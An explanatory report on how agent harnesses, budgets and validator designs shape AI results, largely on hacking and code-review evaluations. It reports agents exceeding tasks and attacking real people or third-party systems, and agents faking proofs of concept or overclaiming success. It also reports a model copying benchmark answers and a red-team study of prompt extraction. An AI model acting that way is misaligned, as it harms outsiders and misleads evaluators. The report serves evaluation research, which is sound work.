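A harness can retry a failed step only if it detects the failure. Capture-the-flag tasks have a nearly perfect check, which is whether the submitted string matches the hidden one. Success is harder to verify in a live network, where a stolen password may open only a decoy account. If each attempt at a step succeeds 90% of the time and the harness can retry once, a harness that detects every failure completes all 20 steps of a task about 82% of the time. If it detects only half of the failures, each step succeeds 94.5% of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9), and all 20 succeed only about 32% of the time.

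**Harmless failure.** A wrong password can lock an account, and a failed exploit can crash the server it was meant to open. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, notes in *CyScenarioBench* that models which do well on single tasks often fail to resolve errors they caused themselves. Failed attempts can also alert defenders. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre observed in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. If one failure in ten leads a defender to shut the attacker out for good, the 92% chance of success falls to about 34%, and further attempts add almost nothing.

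Failures can also harm outsiders. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents with internet access went beyond their task in a small number of runs and took sustained action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the controls AISI added before resuming, including real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. OpenAI's models also compromised third-party systems during internal evaluations in July 2026, as Gertler and colleagues recount.

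The assumptions hold much better when someone is searching a private copy of a program for flaws. The harness can reset the copy after every try, a crash is a fairly reliable sign of a flaw, and nobody else notices a failed try. Retries therefore help a defender reviewing code, or an attacker studying the same code offline, more than they help an agent already inside a monitored network.

### Cyber results at larger budgets

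Until late 2025, evaluators had little reason to run models for long, because many soon got stuck and extra tokens rarely changed the result. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI and Irregular each reran some of their private tasks with much larger budgets, up to 50 million tokens at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular. Both used compaction or something similar to keep long runs within the context window.

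Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a little over five points per doubling, so the next five points would require another 50 million tokens.

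AISI could not precisely separate the contributions of the model and the harness, but its comparison of models with the same type of harness suggests that the ability to use a long run depends on the model. This finding may be specific to cyber tasks, since other researchers' results suggest that it doesn't hold for all software engineering.

Past a certain length, longer runs make each success more expensive. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose a $1 run succeeds 1% of the time, a $10 run 20% and a $100 run 25%. The cost per success is then $100, $50 and $400. In AISI's and Irregular's data on difficult tasks, the cost per success also fell and then rose, because very long runs mostly extend attempts that have already gone wrong. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average.

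A low token limit can hide what a model can do. AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens when it tracks progress over time, because success rates without the cap are too high to compare models. AISI reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six longest tasks under the cap, and on every attempt at the sixth without it.

On the 32-step corporate network, with a limit of 100 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. The early version had a success rate of 3 in 10, and the later version 6 in 10. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, those rates would correspond to a reliability of about 96.3% and 98.4% per step, so a small improvement at each step would double the success rate of the whole attack.

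Real steps are not equally hard, however. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that such a stall could come from a lack of hacking skill at that step or from weak long-term planning. More tokens might help with weak planning but would probably do less for a lack of skill. A full run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, so 50 attempts would cost around $4,250.

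In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of OpenAI's Astra models solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could still be as low as about 74%, but even at that rate an attacker would usually succeed on the first attempt.

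*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run lasted 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. A limit of 50 million tokens, which was generous in AISI's earlier study, would have cut off at least half of these runs, and they would have counted as failures. The older GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429, so the newer model needed a considerably smaller budget for the same attack.

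AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards for the test. The network had automated protection but no security team responding to alerts, so failed attempts had milder consequences than they would in a well-monitored company. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt, though Thesis9 adds that AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

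## How a harness divides work among roles

A harness can use its whole budget on one long run or divide it among several agents with different jobs. A "searcher" or "validator" is usually the same model as the other agents, or another general-purpose model, given a different prompt, context, set of tools and degree of authority over the result. It is rarely a specially trained model.

*Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness of this kind, which looks for flaws in roots of trust, the components that check a computer's software as it starts up. All the agents in a run use the same model. An auditor receives one source file, tools for searching the rest of the project, and up to 150 model calls. A reviewer receives a suspected flaw, up to 200 calls, and an instruction to assume that any code it cannot find is safe. Only the agent that writes proofs of concept can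 edit files and run build commands, and it works in a scratch copy.

Some harnesses also use different models for different jobs. Guo and colleagues describe systems that send planning, coding and verification to separate models, which may differ in ability and price.

### What each role receives and returns

For a review of the upload program, the harness might divide the work like this:

| Role | Receives | Returns | Authority |
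|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | The goal, the budget and the results so far | Assignments for the other agents | Starts and stops agents |
| Searcher | One file or subsystem, with tools for searching the rest | Suspected flaws, each with a location and a reason | Reads code but changes nothing |
| Validator | One suspected flaw and the source code | A verdict with evidence, ideally a test that ran | Runs tests in a sandbox and can close a finding |
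| Reporter | The surviving findings and their evidence | A description, a severity rating and steps to reproduce the flaw | Writes the report but cannot change a verdict |

The orchestrator can be ordinary code or an agent. Mjolnir's is a Python program that runs a fixed list of phases. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) uses an agent to move each finding from stage to stage, and a person reviews whatever is ready for disclosure. A fixed program is easier to predict, while an agent can change the plan when a finding needs different treatment.

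Much of the reporter's work needs no model either. Mjolnir keeps one record per finding, which includes the verdict from every stage and a script that reruns the proof of concept. It can post findings as comments on proposed code changes, and it recalculates each severity score from its parts instead of accepting the model's total.

The validator needs the most careful design. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, is among the organizations that separate searchers from validators. *AnyPoC* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can be worthwhile. The study gave Claude Code and Codex 192 bug reports, half of them false, and asked for a proof of concept or a rejection for each. Claude Code failed to reject 96% of the false reports, and Codex failed to reject 85%. The agents tended to produce something that looked like success, such as a separate program that only imitated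 the bug.

AnyPoC splits the job into three roles. An analyzer checks the report's claims against the code and discards clear errors before the more resource-intensive work begins. A generator writes a proof of concept and runs it. A checker receives the proof of concept and its logs, but not the generator's context, and runs it again in a fresh workspace. With the same models and underlying harnesses, this arrangement rejected 85% of the false reports in the Claude version and 96% in the Codex version.

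The three roles cost about twice as much as one agent, so Zhao and colleagues also ran plain Claude Code twice on every report, for roughly the same money. The two runs together produced a valid proof for 56 of the 96 true reports, compared with 62 for AnyPoC, but they left 366 proofs for a person to check, compared with 82 for AnyPoC. AnyPoC's main benefit was therefore saving human work. But it rejected 28 true reports. Half of the false reports in the test were ones AnyPoC had already rejected in earlier use, which favours it, though it did almost as well on false reports from public bug trackers.

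### Parallel agents, stages and a blackboard

The simplest way to organise several agents is to run them in parallel, without contact, and pool what they find. This suits searching, because runs of the same model find different things. Over five Mjolnir runs on the same firmware, 16 of the 25 distinct issues appeared in only one run. Each agent needs its own copy of the target, or the agents may interfere with each other's work or share information in ways nobody planned.

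In a chain of stages, each agent works on what the previous one passed along. The harness can run the checks that need little compute first, so that the more demanding ones handle fewer cases. Each of Mjolnir's five runs started with about 30 suspected flaws and ended with about nine.

A chain's weakness is that findings rejected at one stage never reach the later ones. MacDonald and colleagues tested Mjolnir on code with 34 known bugs, all fixed after the models' training data ended. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the auditors found 18 of the bugs, but the reviewers wrongly closed 8 of those, 7 before any agent had tried to write a proof of concept. With the stronger Gemini 4 Argon, the reviewers wrongly closed only 2 of 19. The number of real bugs a chain loses can therefore depend on which model does the reviewing.

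Even after those losses, Mjolnir with Flash kept 10 known bugs, while the best single agent with the same model found 7. On another set of firmware, a Mjolnir run with Flash cost about $180 and a single-agent run cost less than $5. Nobody tested how many bugs nearly 40 single-agent runs would have found for the same money, or how many false reports they would have added.

A *blackboard* is a shared workspace where agents post their findings and read each other's. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues trace the design to Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding system described in 1980. *ARIADNE* (2026) emphasises that the board is more than common storage because it accumulates hypotheses, constraints and partial results. In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025), agents communicate only through the board, and a language model acting as the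 control unit picks which agent acts next. One agent criticises posts and another looks for contradictions.

In the upload review, one agent might post that the import page skips the length check. Another agent, studying the function that saves the file, could read the post and see that an overlong name can reach that function. A mistaken post would reach the other agents just as easily, and reading the board uses tokens.

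*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from three companies and giving each setup about the same computing budget. On financial analysis, a team with an orchestrator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent because its members could research different sources at once. On a Minecraft planning test, every kind of team scored between 39% and 70% lower than a single agent. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three turns, while a team split those turns into separate jobs and used up its budget on messages.

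Teams also scored 2% to 15% lower on software repairs, though that part of the study used only 20 tasks. Unchecked parallel agents seemed especially prone to spreading errors. Error amplification, estimated from the agents' logs, was 17.2 for them and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. The effect on final results was much smaller, with overall failure rates about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of a single agent.

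The pattern probably carries over to hacking, though none of these benchmarks is a dedicated hacking test. A search through 500 source files is easy to divide, unlike an intrusion in which each step depends on access gained in the previous one.

### The CSI study

The most direct test of combining harnesses for hacking is the CSI study that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published in May 2026. They ran one model, alias2-mini, in five harnesses on 33 capture-the-flag tasks from Cybench. Three were the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Mistral Vibe. The other two were CAI, a security framework with a small set of tools, and GCAI, a 1,344-line harness that a language model had repeatedly rewritten, keeping only changes that raised its score on Cybench tasks.

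Each harness tried each task once, within the benchmark's time limit for that task. The researchers then ran four of the harnesses, excluding Mistral Vibe, in parallel on separate copies of each task. In one version the harnesses could not communicate, and in the other they shared a notes file as a blackboard. In both versions, the first correct answer ended the run for all four.

| Configuration | Tasks solved (of 33) | Total time | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
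|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 15 | 26.8 hours | $5,122 | $341 |
| Codex | 15 | 18.4 hours | $1,713 | $114 |
| Mistral Vibe | 10 | 21.9 hours | $970 | $97 |
| GCAI | 10 | 30.4 hours | $1,279 | $128 |
| CAI | 7 | 15.9 hours | $727 | $104 |
| Four harnesses, results pooled | 17 | 91.5 hours | $8,841 | $520 |
| Four in parallel, no communication | 17 | 24.0 hours | $7,322 | $431 |
| Four in parallel with a blackboard | 19 | 20.2 hours | $5,480 | $288 |

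Software between the harnesses and the model inserted reminders to read and post notes on the blackboard, but stopped sending them halfway through the time allowed for a task. Codex was the main writer of notes and GCAI the main reader. CAI received no reminders because it had never followed them.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that the best harness is a combination of different ones. Their results clearly show that the harness matters for this model, since the number of solved tasks ranged from 7 to 15, but the case for combining harnesses is weaker. Part of that range may come from CAI's tighter limits on cost and turns.

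The blackboard setup solved two more of the 33 tasks than the parallel run without communication, but each was run only once. Chance alone changed results by about that much. In the parallel run, the same four harnesses solved one task that none had solved separately and failed one that at least one of them had solved.

The paper lists five tasks that the blackboard version solved and the silent one did not. The blackboard also cannot have helped directly with three of them, because CAI solved those and never read or wrote a note. The paper's figures are inconsistent too. Five gains and one loss would bring the total from 17 to 21, not 19, and in an appendix table, CAI alone is listed as solving 19 tasks for $118.

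A fair test would have compared four different harnesses with four runs of the same harness. Suppose one harness always solves 12 tasks, solves another 6 half the time and never solves the rest. It averages 15 tasks per run, like Codex. Over four runs, it would solve about

12 + 6 × (1 − 0.5⁴) ≈ 17.6 tasks,

which is slightly more than the four different harnesses solved together. If its results hardly varied between runs, repetition would add almost nothing. The paper has one relevant figure. With three attempts per task, under different time and cost limits, alias2-mini solved 16. That suggests a small gain from repetition, but it also leaves only one task between three attempts and the pooled results of four harnesses. Three runs of Codex would have cost about $5,140, less than the blackboard.

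The choice of model also limits the conclusion. Alias2-mini is a mid-level model from Alias Robotics, which develops CAI and employs most of the paper's authors. They chose it partly because a stronger model would solve most of the easier tasks and hide differences between harnesses, but they accept that a stronger model might benefit less from a mixture. They also report that in early trials of other ways to coordinate agents, coordination was "largely nominal on a single-model team".

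### The arithmetic of validation

Unlike a capture-the-flag task, a code review has no hidden string to check an answer against, and its searchers usually produce far more false reports than real ones. Zhao and colleagues' searcher, for example, produced about 2,700 reports, which led to the discovery of 121 new bugs (4.5%).

Suppose, then, that searchers produce 1,000 reports, of which 50 are real. A validator passes 90% of the real reports and 5% of the false ones:

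| | Real reports | False reports | Share of reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before validation | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| After one validator | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| After a second, independent validator | 40.5 | 2.4 | 94% |

If a validator receives 19 false reports for every real one, and accepts 90% of the real reports and 5% of the false ones, about half of the reports it accepts are false. Each independent pass that accepts a report multiplies the odds that it is real by 0.90/0.05 = 18, so the odds go from 1:19 to 18:19 after one pass and 324:19 after two.

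The second pass also discards some real bugs. After both passes, about 40 of the original 50 remain, and nobody will look at the other 10 unless the harness keeps the reports it rejects. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the use. A volunteer who maintains a small project may prefer 43 reports that are nearly all real, while a company about to manufacture a chip it cannot later repair may prefer to read all 92.

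Validators that have been measured can discard more real bugs. The Codex version of AnyPoC produced a proof of concept for 63 of 96 true reports and 4 of 96 false ones. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 reports described real bugs, the validator would keep about 33 of them along with 40 false reports. About 45% of the remaining reports would be real, but about a third of the real bugs would be lost.

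### Why two copies of a model are not independent

The jump from 49% to 94% requires the second validator to make its mistakes on different reports from the first, which a second copy of the same model usually doesn't do. Some of a model's errors are random because it samples its output, and repetition can remove those. Others come from something the model learned wrongly or from a misleading passage in the code, and a second copy tends to repeat them because it has the same parameters and reads the same passage.

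In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether agents had been honest about leaving work unfinished. Given the same input eight times, it returned the same verdict every time in 91.1% of 774 cases. Repeating the question can therefore add little, because a consistent judge can also repeat its mistakes.

In the invented example, suppose the second validator is a copy of the first and again passes 98% of the real reports, along with 90% of the false ones that the first passed. About 44 real and 43 false reports remain. The second validator requires another full pass but raises the share of real reports only from 49% to 51%, instead of to 94%.

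Agarwal recounts a case in which ten reviewing agents unanimously confirmed a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The supposed flaw would have let an attacker learn about encrypted messages from the software's responses to altered ones. The agents all assumed that a certain kind of altered message would yield the real key and so produce a different response, but it yields a wrong key and fails like any other. Another agent, starting with a fresh context, compiled OpenSSL and ran a test, which returned identical responses.

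Agents can also unanimously reject a real flaw. In the same project, they rejected one in lcms2, a colour-management library, because triggering it seemed to require a file of at least 174 megabytes. After a person overruled them, an agent assigned to look for other triggers found a 4.8-kilobyte file that worked, and the flaw received an official vulnerability number. These are single cases from one researcher's work, but they show why ten votes from similar agents may be little better evidence than one.

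A standard formula puts a number on this. If *k* reviewers' errors have an average correlation of *r*, their votes are worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would have been expected to do this less than once.

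Two copies of one model are less useful as reviewers than two different models, because their errors are more strongly correlated. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unknown quantities. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from different models. By the formula, two reviewers would count as 1.05 votes in the first case and 1.26 in the second. The values may well differ for code review, but using a different model is clearly only a partial remedy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, as do models from the same developer.

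*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested review by a second model on code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 56.7%. However, two reviews by the strongest other model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper outside model was no better than the original.

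Running the program is a more independent check than asking a model for another opinion, because the result doesn't depend on the model's judgment. But a model usually writes the test, and a test can give misleading results. One of Agarwal's proofs of concept appeared to detect a leak in an encryption library but had only measured its own calculation.

Mjolnir therefore adds a check that uses ordinary code and no model. It marks a proof of concept as unverified if the agent ran nothing or changed anything except test files, and it can lower the agent's verdict but never raise it. Software tests cannot demonstrate some real flaws, such as missing protection against physical tampering. Mjolnir keeps those findings open as unverified, since a failed proof does not show that the code is safe.

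## Measuring the harness's share of a benchmark score

In the CSI study, one model solved between 7 and 15 of the same 33 tasks, depending on its harness. Each score depends not only on the model but also on the harness, the budget of time, tokens or attempts, and the environment, which includes the target system and how the testers grade the work.

Leaderboards tend to rank agents under the model's name. That is fair when every model runs in the same harness with the same budget, but this has been rare. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed earlier results on nine agent benchmarks and found only two where four or more of the models it studied had been run in the same harness.

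### A two-by-two example

Suppose testers run models A and B in harnesses X and Y, with the same tasks and the same budget:

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Gain from using Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 55 | +15 |
| Model B | 50 | 52 | +2 |
| B's lead over A | +10 | −3 | |

The average harness effect is (15 + 2)/2 = 8.5 points in favour of Y. The average model effect is (10 − 3)/2 = 3.5 points in favour of B. The *interaction* is the amount by which the harness effect depends on the model, here 15 − 2 = 13 points. (Some textbooks halve this figure.)

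The interaction between model and harness is large enough to reverse the ranking. Model B leads by 10 points in harness X, but model A leads by 3 in harness Y. The averages don't show this reversal, and neither model's gain from the change of harness is close to the average of 8.5 points.

Published scores often come from different harnesses, which makes comparisons less reliable. If model A's developer reports its result in harness Y and model B's developer uses harness X, A appears to lead by 5 points. If they swap harnesses, B appears to lead by 12 points.

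With more than two models or harnesses, researchers usually compare variances. A variance is the average squared distance of a set of scores from their mean. Model A's two scores each lie 7.5 points from their mean, so their variance is 7.5² = 56.25, and model B's is 1. The average of the two, 28.6, is the harness variance. The same calculation for the two models within each harness gives 25 and 2.25, so the model variance is 13.6. By this measure, the harness matters about 2.1 times as much as the model. Both variances include the interaction between model and harness. Comparing the squares of the average effects, 8.5 points for the harness and 3.5 for the model, excludes the interaction and gives a ratio of 5.9.

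### The case that the harness matters more

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks, the harness often affects the score more than the choice between comparable models. One example is Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long software-engineering tasks. The model solved 45.9% of tasks in a standard harness called SEAL and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points. Within SEAL, the six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other. The figures come from a leaderboard run by Morph, a software vendor. The two harnesses differ in many ways, so the example cannot show which difference mattered.

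Zhang and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment, testing three models in each of three harnesses on 100 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each combination attempted every task twice, with up to 50 steps per attempt. The minimal harness kept the whole history in the context and did not retry failed tool calls. The improved harness summarised older steps, offered fewer tools and returned clearer error messages. The full harness also checked the agent's work at each step, looked for repeated actions and could return to a saved state.

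| Tasks solved (%) | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

The harness variance was 18.48 and the model variance 2.37, a ratio of 7.8. These figures are calculated correctly from the table, but the study's design made a large ratio likely. Zhang and colleagues chose three models with almost equal scores on a public coding leaderboard, which keeps the model variance small. The minimal harness also lacked features that commercial coding agents have, and excluding it lowers the ratio to about 3.3. The researchers do not claim that 7.8 holds generally.

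They also count six of nine possible ranking reversals. Three of the six depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one more success in 200 attempts. The models in question were tied in the first of the two runs. The other three reversals depend on leads of at least two percentage points.

Judging by the logs, the models already had much of the knowledge they needed, and the better harnesses made them more likely to finish. In the minimal harness, an agent often reached a plausible repair but then ran out of steps or broke something else in the program. The improved harness kept the agent more narrowly on task, and the full harness caught more patches that fixed the target problem but broke other tests.

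### Why other studies find less

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that the harness had almost no effect on scores in a repaired version of the benchmark from the Opus 4.5 example. The study ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. GLM-5.3's scores varied by no more than about 1 point across harnesses and Kimi K3's by no more than 1.7, while those of a weaker model, Inkling, ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%. Differences between tasks explained 31.7% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.65%, the harness 0.29%, and the interaction between model and harness 0.36%. The remaining 65% was variation between runs of the same task.

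Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, also found small differences between harnesses. They ran two models in three open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, on 50 command-line tasks. Depending on the harness, Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% to 50% of tasks and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% to 46%. With one attempt per task, even the 8-point gap could be chance. The 50 tasks included six security tasks, giving 12 attempts per harness across the two models. One attempt succeeded in Goose and two in each of the others, which is far too little data to compare harnesses for security work.

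*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison. It paired seven harnesses with ten models on 274 general work tasks, such as updating records and writing reports. For nine of the models, the best and worst harnesses were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. No harness was best for every model.

These studies use different statistics, so their headline figures are hard to compare. Applying the variance calculation from the two-by-two example to each study's published scores puts them on the same scale:

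| Study | Models × harnesses | Harness variance | Model variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 18.5 | 2.4 | 7.8 |
| The same, without the minimal harness | 3 × 2 | 9.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Yao and colleagues, without the two locally run models | 8 × 7 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Vats and Golev | 2 × 3 | 7.6 | 11.0 | 0.7 |
| Yao and colleagues, all models | 10 × 7 | 25.8 | 47.2 | 0.5 |
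| Dan and colleagues | 3 × 3 | 3.7 | 16.8 | 0.2 |

There is no general figure for the harness's share of a score, because the ratio of harness variance to model variance depends heavily on which models and harnesses researchers compare. Adding a much weaker model raises the model variance, and adding a bare harness raises the harness variance. In *Harness-Bench*, the harness and the model matter about equally among the eight models accessed through online services. Including the two weaker, locally run models makes the model matter about twice as much.

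The measured effect of a harness also depends on how difficult the tasks are. When models solve 95% of a benchmark, a better harness can add at most 5 points. Dan and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in that range, so their result is weak evidence about tasks that the same models usually fail. Yao and colleagues similarly found that higher-scoring models varied less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76).

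A single mismatch between model and harness can also produce most of a gap in scores. In 261 runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen3.8-27B in Goose made 69 calls to nonexistent tools, nearly all to read a file. Goose is designed for models to read text files through the shell, which other models did. OpenCode has a tool for reading files, and Qwen made no such errors there. Even after correcting a call, Qwen in Goose sometimes failed to produce the required files, so the missing tool does not explain the whole gap.

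The best harness for a single model can change with the task. *Harness-Bench* gives Kimi K3 its highest general-task score in OpenCode and its lowest in Claude Code. In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of video game programming, Kimi K3 does best in Claude Code and worst in OpenCode.

Specialised harnesses seem to produce larger differences in scores than general ones. Kapoor and colleagues carried out 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, none of them in cybersecurity. On two benchmarks, they compared a harness built for that kind of task with a general-purpose one. The specialised harness did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing scientific papers and in 11 of 12 on software repairs, but cost more in most cases. Zhang and colleagues cite gaps of 34 to 48 points from the software-repair results, far larger than most gaps between general coding agents.

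### Differences in cost

A model can get nearly the same score in two harnesses but use more tokens in one of them. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one harness, where it scored 97.5%, and 1.3 million in another, where it scored 96.0%. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million per solved task in all three harnesses.

Vats and Golev report a much larger gap. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task and OpenCode about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many. These figures include tokens from failed attempts, which is the right measure for someone paying the bill. But the Goose figure is suspiciously low. Goose averaged about 13,500 tokens per attempted task over 18 turns, or 750 per turn, although an agent normally resends its instructions, tool descriptions and history each turn. Goose may have recorded only part of its use. Vats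 and Golev list differences in token accounting as a likely contributor to the gap, though they consider the ratio robust.

In *Harness-Bench*, OpenCode used between 0.8 and 3.7 times as many tokens per task as Goose, depending on the model. The tasks, models and versions were different, but a true 40-fold gap looks doubtful.

Higher spending did not reliably improve results either. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the harness Nanobot cost about three times as much as OpenClaw but fully completed only 24.8% of tasks, compared with OpenClaw's 31.0%. Memory management can cause such waste. Yao and colleagues found that in 38 of 237 runs with another model, Nanobot replaced tool results with a compaction notice before the model received them. In one case, the agent kept rereading small parts of the source code and did not start writing its repair until its 46th request.

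A difference in cost between two agents, like a difference in score, can come from the model as well as the harness. Kapoor and colleagues describe two web agents whose accuracy differed by two percentage points, while one cost $171 to test and the other $1,577. The agents used different harnesses but also different models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the ninefold difference in cost does not measure the effect of the harness alone.

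### One attacking agent in two harnesses

These studies all tested ordinary work, but Lasso Security, a cybersecurity company, tested an attacking agent in two harnesses, LangChain's open-source deepagents framework and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. According to TechTalks' *Why the agent harness matters as much as the model* (2026), five models each attempted 20 missions five times in each harness, for 1,000 runs. The targets were simulated applications in fields such as finance and healthcare. The agent tried to make them reveal their hidden instructions or confidential data, or produce harmful content. Lasso kept the prompt and targets the same and told the agent to use a single tool, which sent messages to the target.

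Averaged over the five models, success rates were almost equal in the two harnesses, deepagents and the Claude Agent SDK. But Kimi K2.6 succeeded in 22 of 100 attempts in deepagents and only 1 of 100 in the SDK. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) gives the rates as roughly 24% and 1%. The SDK uses Anthropic's message format, and the software that translated it for other companies' models interfered with the agent's loop. Kimi's attacks lasted an average of 14.3 turns in deepagents and one turn in the SDK. Claude Sonnet 5 had nearly identical success rates in both harnesses.

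A tester who used only the SDK would have concluded that Kimi K2.6 was almost harmless as an attacker, when the test had mainly measured a faulty connection. It would also be wrong to call deepagents the more dangerous harness in general, because the effect of the harness depended almost entirely on the model. The effect was small on average but very large for one model.

The types of attack that succeeded also changed with the harness. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had similar totals in both harnesses, but attacks extracted hidden instructions more often in one and harmful content more often in the other. Lasso attributes this to where each harness places its own text in the context. In deepagents, about 7,000 characters of framework instructions follow the user's prompt, whereas the SDK puts most of its instructions in the tool descriptions. This explanation is plausible, but Lasso did not test the text's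 position separately from the other differences between the harnesses.

Part of the measured difference came from the cloud provider's content filter, which is separate from both the model and the harness. On the same four missions, the filter blocked about 20 of GPT-5.4's attacks sent through deepagents and none sent through the SDK. The two harnesses formatted their requests differently, and the filter apparently responded to the format.

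Lasso also compared the agents' own reports with the verdicts of a separate judge. The agents claimed 303 successes, but 155 of these, just over half, were failures, and the agents missed 30 real successes. A Lasso engineer told TechTalks that self-grading would have given a success rate of about 42%, when the true rate was 25%. Those percentages imply about 720 runs, so the count presumably excludes some of the 1,000 runs.

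When agents grade their own work, false claims of success can make equally effective harnesses appear to differ. Agents overstated their success by a factor of 1.5 to nearly 2, depending on the configuration. Two harnesses with a true success rate of 20% could therefore score 30% and nearly 40%. Lasso recommends planting a secret in the target and checking whether the agent returns it exactly, as capture-the-flag tasks do.

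### Unequal budgets

Researchers can easily mistake a difference in budget for a difference in harness. Vats and Golev stopped Goose and OpenHands-SDK after 40 turns, but OpenCode had no such setting in their test system, so only the 15-minute limit applied to it. Depending on the model, 12% to 29% of OpenCode's runs went beyond 40 turns. Vats and Golev treat a harness's controls as part of the harness, which makes sense for someone choosing a product but less sense for someone who wants to know whether one set of tools is better than another.

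Harnesses may run under different conditions even when they are given the same limit. Dan and colleagues gave every run 50 minutes, but one of their harnesses also stopped any command that ran longer than 30 seconds, which is its default setting.

Comparing harnesses at the same total cost can reverse their order. Suppose one attempt in harness P costs $1 and succeeds 40% of the time, while one in harness Q costs $3 and succeeds 60% of the time. Q looks better per attempt. For $3, however, P gets three attempts, and if they are independent and a reliable check identifies success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

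1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78, or 78%.

If P always fails the same tasks, the extra attempts don't help and Q remains better. Testers can only find out whether it does by measuring success at several budgets, with repeated attempts.

### Leaked answers

Access to the answers can distort a comparison even more than an unequal budget. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied the reference solution from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it appeared to solve. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of them. The other 114 are about 16% of the original 731 tasks, which is more than the 9.5-point gap between Opus 4.5's two harnesses. A harness with a web tool could therefore seem better at programming just because it lets the model look up the answers.

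A harness can contain answers to the benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues found that a harness distributed with TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, included real test cases in the examples it showed the model. They learned this from analysing the logs after paying for the runs, and discarded the results. On another benchmark, they identified eight cases in which agents had found the correct answers online.

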